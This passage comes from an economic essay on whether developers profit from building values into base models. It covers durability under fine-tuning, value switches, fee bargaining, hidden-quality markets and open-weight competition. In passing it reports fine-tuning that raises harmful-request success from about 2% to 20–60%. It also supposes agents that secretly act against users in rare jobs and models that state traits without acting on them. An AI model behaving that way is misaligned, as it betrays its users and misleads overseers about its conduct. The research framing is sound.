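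| Built-in value | Law firm | Novelists' tool | Security company | Ministry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reports about its own work | Wants it | Wants it | Wants it | Wants it |
| No secret action against the user | Wants it | Wants it | Wants it | Wants it |
| Reporting wrongdoing to outsiders | Must remove it | Has no use for it | Must remove it | Depends on local law |
| Moral comments on the material | Finds them a nuisance | Must remove them | Finds them a nuisance | Wants its own |
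| Refusing dangerous technical detail | Sometimes in the way | Sometimes in the way | Must remove it | Usually wants it |
| Views on family, religion and politics | Hardly matter | Should follow the character | Hardly matter | Must suit the country |

Nearly every customer wants the first two values, so a developer can build them in with little risk to its sales. Some customers would pay to remove the next three. Preferences on the last one differ by market, so no single setting will please everybody. The content of the constitution therefore affects b, the share of revenue where wishes conflict, far more than the stage of training at which the model learns it.

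### Training on something unrelated

The third premise assumes that all further training is alike. But a firm that teaches a model contract law is not trying to change its values, while the maker of the novelists' tool is trying to change at least how the model behaves. The evidence is different for the two cases.

To test the unrelated kind, Minder and colleagues trained each finished model on 60,000 chemistry-education samples. Every version then did worse on the constitution and the moral dilemmas, but the two trained with reflections from the first token stayed ahead. Refusals weakened more. On one collection of harmful requests, the share that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and introducing values early gave no clear protection.

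When the team mixed in just 3,000 safety conversations from the original post-training, equal to 5% of the chemistry samples, the scores on values recovered and the success rate of harmful requests returned to about 2%. A developer could supply such conversations with its model, and a customer who wants the values would have little reason not to use them. But they also restored the plain version's refusals, so a developer concerned only with refusals could offer this remedy without building values into the base model.

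When Tice and colleagues trained their finished models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, the rates of misaligned choices stayed near their post-training levels. That was also true of the ordinary model, so the test shows that this training was mild but can't show that early values are unusually durable. The questions came from material the models had already seen in midtraining, whereas the chemistry training was so disruptive that the models could no longer answer with a single letter.

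In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) introduced the rewritten pages, refusals and warning markers of Maini and colleagues to 1.7-billion-parameter models at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it or after 60%. They then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics. In ordinary use, the models given this material from the start or after 20% resisted harmful requests best. Models that received it earlier also saw more safety text in total, so timing may not fully explain the result.

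### Can durable training help the customer too?

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) found in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* that the skills a model retains need not hamper the customer's own training. In one experiment, they pretrained a 135-million-parameter model on web text, post-trained it on music and then fine-tuned it on chemistry, as a customer might. They compared this with a version that also had some of the music data mixed into pretraining.

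Right after post-training, models with and without early exposure to music were about equally good at music. After the chemistry training, the models with early exposure had forgotten less of it. Across four combinations of music, chemistry and instruction-following, models with early exposure also did better on the customer's new task for a given amount of forgetting. Experiments on models with a billion parameters showed the same pattern.

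The improvement didn't come only from seeing more data. When Feng and colleagues showed each model the music data only once, moving some of it into pretraining made the model worse at music at first but better after the chemistry training. The final model did best when some, but not all, of the music data was in pretraining. The researchers suggest that a skill learned alongside general text gets more specialised features inside the model, which later training disturbs less.

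These models were tiny, and training may not affect values the way it affects knowledge of music. Still, the result suggests that a developer's durable values need not make a model worse at a law firm's legal work. It also gives customers with valuable data a reason to get involved earlier. Feng and colleagues cite previous work in which adding specialist data to pretraining gave better performance in the specialty than fine-tuning alone. A bank could pay a developer to include its records, or its own code of conduct, in a base model made for it. The bank would want the model to learn this material readily and retain it afterwards.

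### Training against the values

Customers who want the opposite of a built-in value face a different question, and the best-known theory about it concerns post-training. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models are elastic, meaning that further training easily pulls them back towards what they learned in pretraining. They treat a model as a way of compressing its training data, since a model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits. If the pretraining data is k times as large as the alignment data, a small amount of new training damages the two unequally:

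damage to the fit with alignment data ≈ k × damage to the fit with pretraining data

The researchers compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker one more. The models of Tice and colleagues had 550 billion tokens of base training and about 4 billion of conversation, so k would be nearly 140.

In one experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews and then on up to 2,000 negative ones. The models with more positive training started out more positive, but lost that positivity faster and ended up less positive than the others. The initial drop was steeper in larger models, across sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and in models with more pretraining. In another experiment, moving a model back towards an earlier stage of its fine-tuning was easier than moving it forward in all 27 comparisons.

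The pull would favour values the developer put into pretraining, but less than supporters of built-in values may hope. In the theory, its strength depends on the size of each body of data, and text about values is a small part of pretraining. The 5.5 billion tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs would pull about as strongly as the 4 billion tokens of conversation, and the 41 million tokens about a model spec would pull far less than either. Ordinary web text, which the developer didn't choose for its morals, would pull hardest by a wide margin. Early values would gain much from elasticity only if they changed how the model handles everything else it reads, which is the hope behind reflections but not an established result.

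A model can also retain traces of a behaviour after further training has reversed it. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes models that were trained to write positive reviews, then trained in the opposite direction until their behaviour returned to its starting point. They still gave the positive reviews a higher probability than a model that had neither round of training. After the longest positive training, the difference was 0.126 in log-probability, which makes each token about 13% more likely. Models that had more of the positive training also relearned the behaviour faster. A value that a customer has trained away may therefore return more easily than the customer expects, whether or not the customer wants it back.

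Training that directly opposes built-in values has easily overridden them. The clearest case is the trading charter, which fewer than 200 contrary examples overturned. Good examples in pretraining have also failed to prevent the wider misbehaviour that harmful data on other subjects can cause, as when Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on bad medical, financial and sports advice.

A determined customer with access to the parameters can usually remove the values that developers can build in today, so for those values c is low and the third premise is weak.

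### The dilemma of persistence

This answer creates a problem for the developer. If values persist, they protect the developer's reputation but limit what customers can make. If they wash out, customers are free but the developer has paid for nothing. The distinction between unrelated and opposed training narrows the dilemma:

| | Values persist | Values wash out |
|---|---|---|
| The customer trains on something unrelated | The customer keeps a well-behaved model, and the developer keeps its protection | The customer gets a worse model without asking for it |
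| The customer trains against the values | The developer is protected, and the customer is frustrated | The customer gets what it wants, and the developer loses its protection |

In the first row the two parties want the same thing, and Harvey and Cursor belong there, judging by their published rewards. The conflict is in the second row. An ideal built-in value would persist through two months of training on legal exercises but could be overridden with a few hundred deliberate counterexamples. Current evidence is closer to this ideal than either side tends to assume, although training of the first kind weakens values more than a developer would like.

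Making values harder to remove would change the fourth premise. A customer that dislikes a value can put up with it and lose v over the life of the product, train it away at a cost of r, or move to another supplier at a cost of w. The customer leaves only if w is the smallest of the three.

Suppose preachy villains would cost the novelists' tool $200,000 in lost subscriptions. Retraining the model costs $30,000 and moving to another costs $80,000, so the company retrains and stays. If the developer made the value so durable that removing it cost $150,000, the company would leave. Durability loses customers when it raises the cost of removal, r, above the cost of moving, w. That second cost may be falling. ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI*, a survey by an investment firm, found that companies building AI products use about 3.1 model providers on average, up from 2.8 six months earlier. A company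 that already has three providers can move a task between them with little effort.

In the same survey, reliability and accuracy ranked first among reasons for choosing a model, and cost ranked second. A customer may accept many drawbacks from a supplier that leads on these. Anthropic builds its constitution into Claude, and according to Constantin it reminded investors that Harvey still needs its Opus model for the hardest tasks. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but the claim is consistent with Tenet's score. Harvey's founders had moved work away from rented models because of the bills, but kept renting where the rented model was better.

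### Values with a switch

A developer could avoid part of the conflict by making some values appear only under certain conditions. In an accidental example from the persona study, the first-token version showed its special advantage in moral dilemmas only when post-training used answers in the persona's voice. To find the cause, Minder and colleagues separately varied the answers and the marker that introduces the assistant's turn. Matching the answers produced the gain, and matching the marker had little effect.

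A downstream firm that starts from such a base model and does its own post-training would probably get an assistant that handles the dilemmas much as an ordinary assistant does. A firm that wants the persona could use the developer's conversations instead. One base model would serve both firms, at no extra cost to the second. This flexibility would make the model easier to sell, but it is a weakness for anyone hoping that early values will protect the public from careless downstream firms.

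However, the gains in following the constitution and resisting jailbreaks depended much less on matching answers, so some effects of the training persist whether or not the answers match. If a customer's chatbot occasionally cited an article from another company's constitution, the customer would want an explanation.

Tags give more deliberate control, because whoever runs the model chooses how to use them. With Maini and colleagues' warning marker, a customer could turn the look-ahead search off for a crime novel and on for a children's website. Sam and colleagues found that steering with the marker worked best when the tags were in the training data from the first token, whereas models run without the search often did better when the safety text was introduced later. Developers therefore have a reason to start early if they want to sell this control, though perhaps not if they want fixed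 good behaviour.

Learned switches can also be unreliable, as the invented "quarantine" token was at two of the three model sizes tested. A faulty switch can stop the novelist from getting a villain or let one appear on the children's website.

When a value can be switched on or off, who controls the switch depends on how the developer releases the model. If customers use the model through an API, the developer can decide which of them may use the switch. If the weights are open, anyone can set it either way, so the value protects the public only if the customer leaves it on.

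### Several versions of one product

The alternative is to sell separate models. The cheese experiment of Li and colleagues suggests that a developer could make them by training copies of one pretrained model on documents written for different markets, then reusing most of its post-training examples. The documents would be cheap, but the method worked in only about half of the tests by Baines and colleagues, so the developer would have to check every version.

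The larger cost comes afterwards, since each copy needs its own post-training, including any long reinforcement learning. Call this cost F, and let m be the profit from customers whom the new version keeps. E is the cost of testing the additional behaviour. A separate version pays if

m > F + E

A switch in a single model saves F but can fail or fall into the wrong hands. If this happens with probability p and costs the developer H, the switch pays if

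m > E + p·H

The switch is therefore better when p·H is less than F. If F were $4 million and H were $100 million, both invented figures, the developer should prefer the switch only if the chance of a costly failure is below 4%. If a long run of reinforcement learning raised F to $20 million, that threshold would rise to 20%. Separate versions suit the ministry, which needs a stable character and can justify a large contract. A switch suits the novelists' tool better because the tool is too small for a version of its own and a failure there would usually cause embarrassment rather than injury.

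The security company is harder to classify. Its market may be large enough to pay for a separate version, and a leaked switch could do great harm. A developer can sell it a version with fewer refusals after checking who it is, and leave refusals out of the base model so there is less to undo. Leaving them out reduces safety only slightly, because refusals are the behaviour for which early training showed the least advantage over midtraining.

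Customers do not need a switch that lets a model be dishonest about its own work or act secretly against its user. None of the four customers would pay for one, and a buyer who knew the switch existed would have to wonder whether it had been used.

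## Who earns the return on a safer base model

Building a value into a base model can lose the developer money even if every customer wants it. Downstream firms and their users may gain a great deal from an honest model but pay little more for it than for an ordinary one. The developer's share of the benefit, s, depends largely on the terms it negotiates with the firms that build on its model, and on whether buyers can tell a safer model from an ordinary one.

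### A shared technology

Economists have studied this problem in steam power, electric motors and computer chips, which they call general-purpose technologies because many industries build on them. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg argued in *General Purpose Technologies* (1995) that such technologies attract too little investment. A better chip raises the value of every product that contains it, but the chipmaker collects only part of the increase. Firms that use the chip also ignore how their inventions benefit each other by enlarging the market for chips, which gives the chipmaker a reason to improve chips for everyone.

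Suppose a developer could spend $4 million on building values into a base model, and ten downstream firms would each gain $1 million as a result. The developer would need to collect 40% of the $10 million total gain to break even. If it could collect only 30%, or $3 million, it would decline to invest, and the developer and the firms together would forgo a net gain of $6 million. If the developer also saved $1.5 million on later training and incidents (A), a 30% share would be enough.

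The firms could also pay the developer $400,000 each, which would leave every one of them $600,000 better off. But a developer with only one base model can't withhold the model's values from a firm that refuses to pay, so each firm does best if the other nine cover the cost.

Some of the benefit goes to people who never deal with the developer. *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (Rochet and Tirole, 2003) studies companies that bring two groups together, such as console makers, who need both players and game studios. Neither group considers how its choices benefit the other, so the company has to decide whom to charge. Sony, Sega and Nintendo treated players as a loss leader and made their money from studios. Makers of PC operating systems made their money from users and supported the firms that wrote applications.

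A developer could likewise charge downstream firms for benefits that their users receive, and the firms could recover the fee through their own prices. Rochet and Tirole (2005) explain in *Two-Sided Markets* that if buyer and seller can freely adjust the price between them, a charge on either has the same effect, as with value-added tax. The choice of whom to charge does matter if the seller can't pass the charge on, for instance because each payment would be too small to be worth collecting.

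A free, ad-funded homework helper might run on a model that answers "I don't know" instead of guessing. Pupils would learn fewer false facts, but they pay nothing and advertisers pay by the view, so the company has no extra income from which to pay the model's developer. People outside the arrangement can also benefit, such as the target of a fraud that the model refuses to help with, but they have no contract through which anyone could charge them.

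### Bargaining over the fee

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, derives the developer's share from a bargaining model. One developer serves several competing firms. In the paper's example they are travel agencies, whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The game has four steps:

1. The developer decides how many safety-training examples to pay for, n.
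2. Each firm bargains with the developer over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how many examples of its own to add, k.
4. The firms choose how much to produce, and the market sets the prices.

The developer bears none of the cost of accidents in the main version of the model. It still has a reason to invest, because firms will pay more for a model that causes them fewer accidents. Each unit a firm produces costs it

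c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b determines how much accidents add to it. A larger β makes accidents fall faster as the safety data grows. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1, which makes the developer's examples count for less than the firm's own. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 examples from the developer reduce accidents as much as 100 from the firm.

That assumption is plausible, because a travel agency's past complaints probably resemble its future ones more closely than anything a developer would write. But preparing a firm's own data can be expensive. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) cites a report that Thomson Reuters used 4,000 hours of work by lawyers and engineers to prepare 30,000 legal questions, or eight minutes per question.

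Tsoy finds that every firm tops up the developer's work to the same total, k*:

k = max(0, k* − n^ρ), with k* = (β·b·V / λ)^(1/(1+β))

V is the profit a firm gains per unit of cost reduction, and λ is the price of one of the firm's own examples. When the developer does more, each firm does less, and the product ends up exactly as safe as before unless the developer's work alone exceeds k*. Above that level, the firms add nothing and the developer's work makes products safer.

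The developer bargains with the firms after it has spent its money, so it can't make them share that expense. It can only take part of what the model is worth to them. If the fee is a flat subscription, the developer's share of that value equals its bargaining power, a number between 0 and 1. A fee per token brings in less because it raises the firm's cost on every sale. The firm then loses customers to rivals, so the fee hurts it by more than the developer receives.

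By Tsoy's formulas, if ten firms sell close substitutes (0.9 on a scale where 1 means interchangeable), a developer with half the bargaining power collects 50% of the firms' gain with subscriptions but only about 30% with per-token fees. In the $4 million example, the type of fee alone would determine whether the developer invests.

While firms are still adding examples of their own, the developer's most profitable choice is

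n = (m · s · ρ · λ / λₚ)^(1/(1−ρ))

where m is the number of firms, s the developer's share of their gain and λₚ the price of one of the developer's examples. The next table applies this to ten firms that each want a total of 600. It assumes that ρ is 0.5, that a firm's own example costs $100 and that a developer's example costs $1.

| Developer's share of the gain | Developer's examples | Worth to each firm | Each firm adds | Spending by everyone |
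|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22,500 | 150 | 450 | $472,500 |
| 50% | 62,500 | 250 | 350 | $412,500 |
| 100% | 250,000 | 500 | 100 | $350,000 |

A developer that receives half the gain buys a quarter of the number of examples that would be best for the industry, and one that receives 30% buys 9%. The products are equally safe in every row, but in this model the industry usually pays more for that safety when the developer invests too little, because each firm separately collects data that the developer could have supplied to all ten.

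Competition has the opposite effect on the firms. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. Those customers are a gain for the agency but not for the industry as a whole. With the same ten firms and β equal to 1, each firm aims for nearly three times as much safety data as would maximise their combined profit. But competition also shrinks profits, so adding firms lowers the total amount of data each one aims for.

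This is "too much" safety only when judged by profit, which leaves out injuries that firms don't have to pay for. Tsoy includes these injuries in an appendix and finds that they don't always justify more investment, because safer models lower costs, which leads firms to produce more, and even the best training doesn't prevent every accident.

### Testing the assumptions

Safety data never makes a model less useful in Tsoy's framework, because firms already want the balance of safety and usefulness that minimises their costs, and extra data only brings the model closer to it. Developers can also mix in ordinary training data to protect other skills. This reasoning is reasonable for a travel agency that trains its own chatbot. It fits built-in values less well, because the developer chooses one balance for every customer, and some of the models given values early in training lost two to four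 points on benchmarks.

A modest loss of usefulness can change the developer's decision. If each of the ten firms gains $1 million from fewer accidents but loses $300,000 because the model is less capable, the total gain falls to $7 million. A developer that collects half gets $3.5 million and no longer covers its costs. Tsoy's main model also assumes the firms are all alike, so it leaves out a company that makes a tool for novelists and would pay to avoid the values a law firm wants.

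The equation also treats the developer's examples and the firm's as substitutes, but Li and colleagues found that early documents made later chats more effective, by a factor of about 40 in one model. Suppose the developer's text multiplies the effect of each firm's examples by g, for an effective total of g·k. The firm then buys fewer examples, but its effective total rises by a factor of g^(1/(1+β)). With g at 40 and β at 1, a firm that used to buy 600 examples would buy 95, which would have the effect of about 3,800. Early values would then make the finished products safer and also make safety cheaper to achieve, and a developer that invested too little would leave the products less safe.

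A more serious limitation is that the analysis leaves out catastrophes. Tsoy acknowledges dealing with minor errors that become steadily rarer as data accumulates. A one-in-10,000 chance each year of doing $1 trillion of harm is an expected loss of $100 million a year. But a downstream firm worth $50 million can lose only that much, so its own expected loss is $5,000 a year. That is the most it would pay a developer to remove the danger, and bargaining over fees can't make it pay for the rest of the expected harm.

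In another appendix, the developer is liable for accidents. If a regulator only moves some existing liability from the firms to the developer, the developer raises its fees to match and nobody's investment changes. Adding new liability increases investment if training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, it mostly lowers profits, and investment may fall. The developer can pass on a fine more easily than damage to its reputation. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the S-1, which the company filed before selling shares to the public, lists the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks to investors. If safer behaviour protects such a reputation, the benefit counts towards A, and the developer keeps all of it.

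Tsoy also argues that rival developers would lower the fees without changing the investment. A rival's offer gives each firm a better alternative, but the developer still collects its share of any further improvement. This holds only if changing supplier is costly; otherwise, developers would undercut each other until none earned anything from its customers. Companies that already use three model providers, as ICONIQ found was typical, are close to being able to switch without cost.

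### When each side leaves the work to the other

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, put the bargaining first. A developer and a downstream firm agree how to split the revenue, then the developer brings the model up to some level of performance, and finally the firm improves it further. In the simplest version, each one's cost rises with the square of its own improvement. If the developer's share of revenue is δ, the two improvements are

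developer: δ / (2c₀)  firm: (1 − δ) / (2c₁)

where c₀ and c₁ measure how expensive improvement is for each. The firm's contribution doesn't depend on how good the model was when it arrived.

A developer that could set the revenue split would sometimes leave a share to the firm that adapts and sells its model. If improving the model costs the firm half as much as it costs the developer, the developer earns most by keeping two-thirds of the revenue, because the remaining third pays the firm to do work it can do more cheaply. When there are many firms, some improve the model, some sell it unchanged, and some don't sell it at all. Built-in values matter most when a firm sells the model unchanged, because its users get whatever the developer left in it.

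The same three researchers turned to safety rules in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025). Safety now brings in the revenue, and a regulator can set a minimum level for the developer, the firm or both. Their worked examples set revenue per unit of safety and both cost factors to 1. If the two sides split revenue equally, the results are:

| Rule | Developer's level | Final level | Developer's profit | Firm's profit |
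|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Firm must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and firm 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The rule in the middle row requires slightly less safety than the market already delivered. But the developer now knows that the firm must reach 0.49 regardless, so it leaves all the safety work to the firm. Safety falls, and the firm loses almost all of its profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that for every revenue split that gives both sides a share, some weak rule has this effect. The range of harmful rules is wider when the developer has the larger share.

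Rules for both sides double the level of safety and raise both profits by a third. The two companies could not reach this result on their own. If the developer voluntarily raised safety to 0.5, the firm would still add only 0.25, its most profitable step. The developer's profit would then fall to 0.125, so it doesn't try. The rules let each side rely on the other, which is why Laufer and colleagues call regulation a commitment device. They suggest this may be one reason some companies ask for regulation.

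In Tsoy's model, a minimum does not backfire this way. A minimum below k* changes nothing, because each firm would top up to k* without it. A developer that cut back would also receive a lower fee, since the firms bargain after seeing the model and pay less for one that leaves them more work. In the other model, the firm adds the same amount whatever it receives, so a cut by the developer lowers the final level one for one until that level reaches the minimum. The revenue split is already settled, so the developer's share does not fall when it leaves more work to the firm.

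Which model fits better depends on the behaviour. A firm can add the safe behaviour itself when its own examples show the rule clearly. It doesn't know what to add for situations that nobody's examples cover, so it doesn't fill the gaps the developer leaves there. The backfiring model fits those situations better, and they are where built-in values matter most.

Competition among the firms can have a different effect when quality attracts customers, as Qian and colleagues assume, than when safety lowers costs, as Tsoy assumes. In Qian and colleagues' model, two firms pay a developer to fine-tune its model on their data and then sell rival products. When customers are more sensitive to differences in price, both firms cut prices, earn less from each additional customer and buy less fine-tuning. When customers are more sensitive to differences in quality, the firms buy more fine-tuning, and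 their profits fall while the developer's profit rises.

If customers compare products partly on safety, a developer gains from making safety easy to compare, even at its own customers' expense. Comparison is currently difficult. Qian and colleagues mention DoNotPay, which advertised its product as the "world's first robot lawyer", a claim the product fell well short of.

### Buyers who can't see what they pay for

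*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains how hidden quality can ruin a market. Buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars find that price too low and withdraw them, which lowers the average quality, and the price falls again.

Suppose a value that prevents rare disasters is worth $100,000 a year to a customer and costs the developer $60,000 per customer to provide. Many developers say their models have it, and half of them are right. A customer who can't tell which will pay at most $50,000 extra. The honest developers lose at least $10,000 on each customer and stop providing it. Soon all the remaining claims are false, and customers pay nothing extra.

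Values that show only in rare situations are especially hard to check. Suppose an ordinary agent secretly acts against its user in one job out of 10,000, and a better agent does so in one out of 100,000. A customer that tries each on 200 jobs has a 98% chance of seeing no such failure even from the ordinary agent. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 jobs, the customer would need about 30,000 jobs without a failure. Fireworks AI reported a cost of $5.92 for each of Harvey's legal assignments. At that price, the trial would cost almost $180,000, not including the cost of checking the work.

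Values that affect ordinary work are easier to sell. A lawyer soon notices if a model invents precedents or claims to have read a document it didn't open. The companies that ICONIQ surveyed ranked reliability and accuracy above cost, so they probably already pay for this kind of honesty under those names.

Consumer surveys give developers limited reason to expect a return. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed people on what they would pay for AI agents to take over various tasks. Each one-unit rise in trust in AI multiplied the odds of being willing to pay a monthly fee by 1.52, which would turn a 50% chance into 60%. Among those willing to pay, trust had no significant effect on the amount. This suggests that a trusted developer gains customers more than it gains higher prices. The median amounts were also small, at $8.99 a month for help at work and $2 for mental health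 and emotional support, where a model's values may matter most. The questions were hypothetical, and people can trust a model that doesn't deserve it.

People can also misjudge how a model will behave. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what a chatbot would choose on a user's behalf in nine problems about risk, patience, sharing and strategy. They earned ten cents for each prediction within 10% of the chatbot's average choice. As the title indicates, their predictions were not reliable, even though the problems were simple and money was at stake.

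*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) describes a better way to measure what people will pay. Respondents chose between pairs of AI plans that differed in monthly price and in promises about whether staff read conversations, whether the company trains on them, and whether answers contain sponsored content. A company can write each of these promises into a contract. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on dispositions such as not acting secretly against the user, so there is no direct estimate of what buyers would pay for them.

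In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judges that the filing plays down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. On his reading, Anthropic will admit embedded outside evaluators, but wants the whole industry to join before it limits the pace of its work on the most advanced models. If safety work clearly let a company charge more, the company would have good reason to tell investors. The filing is therefore evidence that safety work doesn't clearly raise Anthropic's prices, but the evidence is weak because a prospectus is cautious and written for investors rather than customers.

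### Making hidden quality visible

Akerlof discussed institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names and licensing. A guarantee works if it is cheaper for the better seller. If the two developers in the earlier example promised to pay $50,000 each time their model secretly acted against a user, the guarantee would cost the better developer an average of 50 cents per job and the other $5. The worse developer couldn't match the offer without charging noticeably more. However, fault would be difficult to prove, since a developer could blame a failure on the customer's instructions or further training.

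Reputation can take the place of a guarantee when customers can punish a seller later. Suppose a developer earns an extra $5 million a year because customers trust it, and spends $4 million a year on the values that justify the trust. At an interest rate of 10%, the net $1 million a year is worth $10 million today. If the developer secretly stopped spending and customers found out after two years, it would collect only $8.7 million in present value, less than it would earn by staying honest. If they took three years, it would collect $12.4 million, and cheating would be more profitable. Reputation therefore protects values that matter in everyday jobs much better than those that matter once in 100,000 jobs, because customers would take longer to notice that the rarely needed ones were missing.

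Outside audits and published tests can shorten the wait. In a lecture quoted in Athenarium's *Cars and lemons*, the economist David Autor explains that when sellers can disclose quality credibly and cheaply, the best seller publishes its results. Buyers then lower their estimate of every seller that hasn't published, so "the good products drive down the price of the bad ones." This gives the next best seller a reason to publish too, and eventually only the worst stay silent.

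For AI models, credibility is the hard part. Once a test is public, a developer can train on similar scenarios, and Google DeepMind's early attempts showed that a model can state the intended traits without acting on them. An auditor needs scenarios the developer hasn't seen, and many thousands of them to detect rare failures. But it has to run them only once per model, whereas without an auditor each customer would need to run its own 30,000 jobs. If a hundred customers shared the $180,000 trial, each would pay $1,800. The audit would also need to cover the finished product, because a downstream firm's training can undo the behavior the auditor saw in the base model.

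None of this yet shows that an audit or a good safety score lets a developer charge more. s may be substantial for values that buyers can see in daily use, but a cautious developer should assume that it is close to zero for protection against rare failures until buyers can verify that protection.

### When the developer sells its own applications

A developer with its own assistant or coding tool doesn't have to bargain with a downstream firm over that product. In the earlier example, ten products each gain $1 million. If the developer collects 30% of the gain from other firms but keeps all of it on products it owns, it receives $3.7 million with one product of its own, which is less than the $4 million cost. With two it receives $4.4 million and invests. The other eight firms also benefit, although their payments alone would not have covered the cost.

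Ownership can also serve as a commitment device. In the example of Laufer and colleagues, a single company that did both jobs would choose a final safety level of 1.00 and earn 0.5, exactly the combined result of the two rules. Because it pays for both steps, it has no reason to leave work for a partner.

Accidents also do more damage to such a company. In the consumer survey with the choice experiment, 98.9% of respondents had heard of ChatGPT and 95.8% of Gemini. When one of these products causes a scandal, the public blames a name it already knows. A developer that supplies a little-known travel agency is less visible to the public, so the developer benefits less when the agency's chatbot behaves well.

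A developer that sells directly still doesn't capture the full return. Users keep whatever a product is worth to them beyond its price, they can't see rare failures, and the developer can't charge outsiders for sparing them harm. It also wouldn't make sense for the developer to take over every field, because specialist firms have data and expertise that make the last improvements cheaper for them. This is why even the all-powerful developer in *Fine-Tuning Games* sometimes leaves them a third of the revenue.

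A developer that both sells applications and licenses its base model also faces a conflict, because making the base model safer improves the products of rivals that license it as well as its own. If customers choose between those products partly on safety, the developer may prefer to put its best safety work into post-training, which it can keep for itself. To keep built-in values from licensees, it would have to license an older base model or train a second one. A company that sells only finished assistants and API access doesn't face this conflict, since its rivals never receive the base model.

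## Competition from open-weight models

A company that keeps its base model to itself doesn't hand its safety work to rivals, but it still competes with developers that give their models away. If one of those rivals puts no deliberate values into its model, customers who dislike the values have somewhere to go. A customer will move to the open-weight model when

price saving + nuisance of the values − worth of the assurance > worth of the capability lead + cost of switching

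Suppose a company would save $400,000 over a contract by moving to an open-weight model. The developer's model is more capable, which is worth $250,000 to the company, and switching would cost $200,000. If the model's values make no difference to the company, it stays, because moving would lose it $450,000 to save $400,000. If the nuisance the values cause outweighs the assurance they provide by $80,000, moving loses it only $370,000, so it leaves. A company that would save $1 million leaves either way. Values change the outcome only for customers who were already close to moving, and they can lead such a customer to stay or to leave.

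Leaving out built-in values saves an open-weight rival little money, so it doesn't explain the rival's low price. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, adding reflections to a corpus of 20 trillion tokens at the persona study's rate would cost about $1.6 million, which is little compared with the cost of training a leading model. The lack of built-in values can win a rival customers only if its model is similarly capable and those customers can switch easily and dislike the values more than they value the assurance those values provide.

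### How close the open models are

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. Nobody has measured the alignment tax in index points, but at that rate a tax of one point would shorten a closed developer's lead by about two weeks.

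The gap is wider in some subjects. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, when the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. The UK's AI Safety Institute estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

In coding, open-weight models had almost caught up with closed ones by the autumn. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). Kimi's weights were available to download by early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

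Other open models are further behind. Inkling, which the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026, scored 63.8% on an older version of the same test, compared with 89.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company describes Inkling as a good starting point for customization, not as the strongest model available.

Many buyers don't need the strongest model. Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, quotes the head of DevRev, a maker of customer-support software, who found almost the same accuracy from open-weight and leading closed models on ordinary business tasks. A developer can rely on its capability lead to keep customers who dislike its models' values only for the hardest work, not for routine tasks such as answering questions about a late delivery.

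### How far businesses have moved

The evidence on adoption is mixed. In August 2026, Scott Likens of the consulting firm PwC told Kulp that clients constantly asked about open-weight models but weren't yet using them at scale. Smartsheet, which makes work-management software, was exploring open models but still mostly used models from Anthropic and Amazon.

The same month, open-weight models handled 56% of the tokens passing through a gateway run by the software company Vercel, up from 7% in December 2025, according to Gillin. A gateway lets a customer send requests to many developers' models through one connection.

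Much of the difference probably comes from counting tokens instead of dollars. MIT Sloan reports a study by the researchers Nagle and Yue of OpenRouter, another gateway, between May and September 2025. Closed models had almost 80% of the tokens but nearly 96% of the revenue, so a token from a closed model cost about six times as much on average:

(96 / 80) / (4 / 20) = 6

If the same price ratio applied to Vercel's traffic in August 2026, open-weight models would have had 56% of the tokens but only about 18% of the spending. Customers also seem to use open models for cheap, high-volume work and closed ones for the rest. According to Gillin, companies are matching models to tasks without abandoning the leading closed models.

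Gateway customers are also unusual because they have already made switching easy, whereas a company that wants to run an open model itself must choose the model, arrange the hardware and test the results. Kulp found open models more popular in heavily regulated industries such as finance and healthcare, where keeping data on the company's own machines may justify that effort. Nagle and Yue concluded that even OpenRouter's customers were passing up large savings in 2025. Something other than price kept them from switching, such as habit, trust in a brand or not knowing how good the alternatives had become.

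Switching is therefore easy for software companies that already route work between models and still fairly hard for most others. The growth on Vercel's gateway suggests that the first group deserves more attention, because these companies also buy a lot of tokens.

### Do customers leave because of values?

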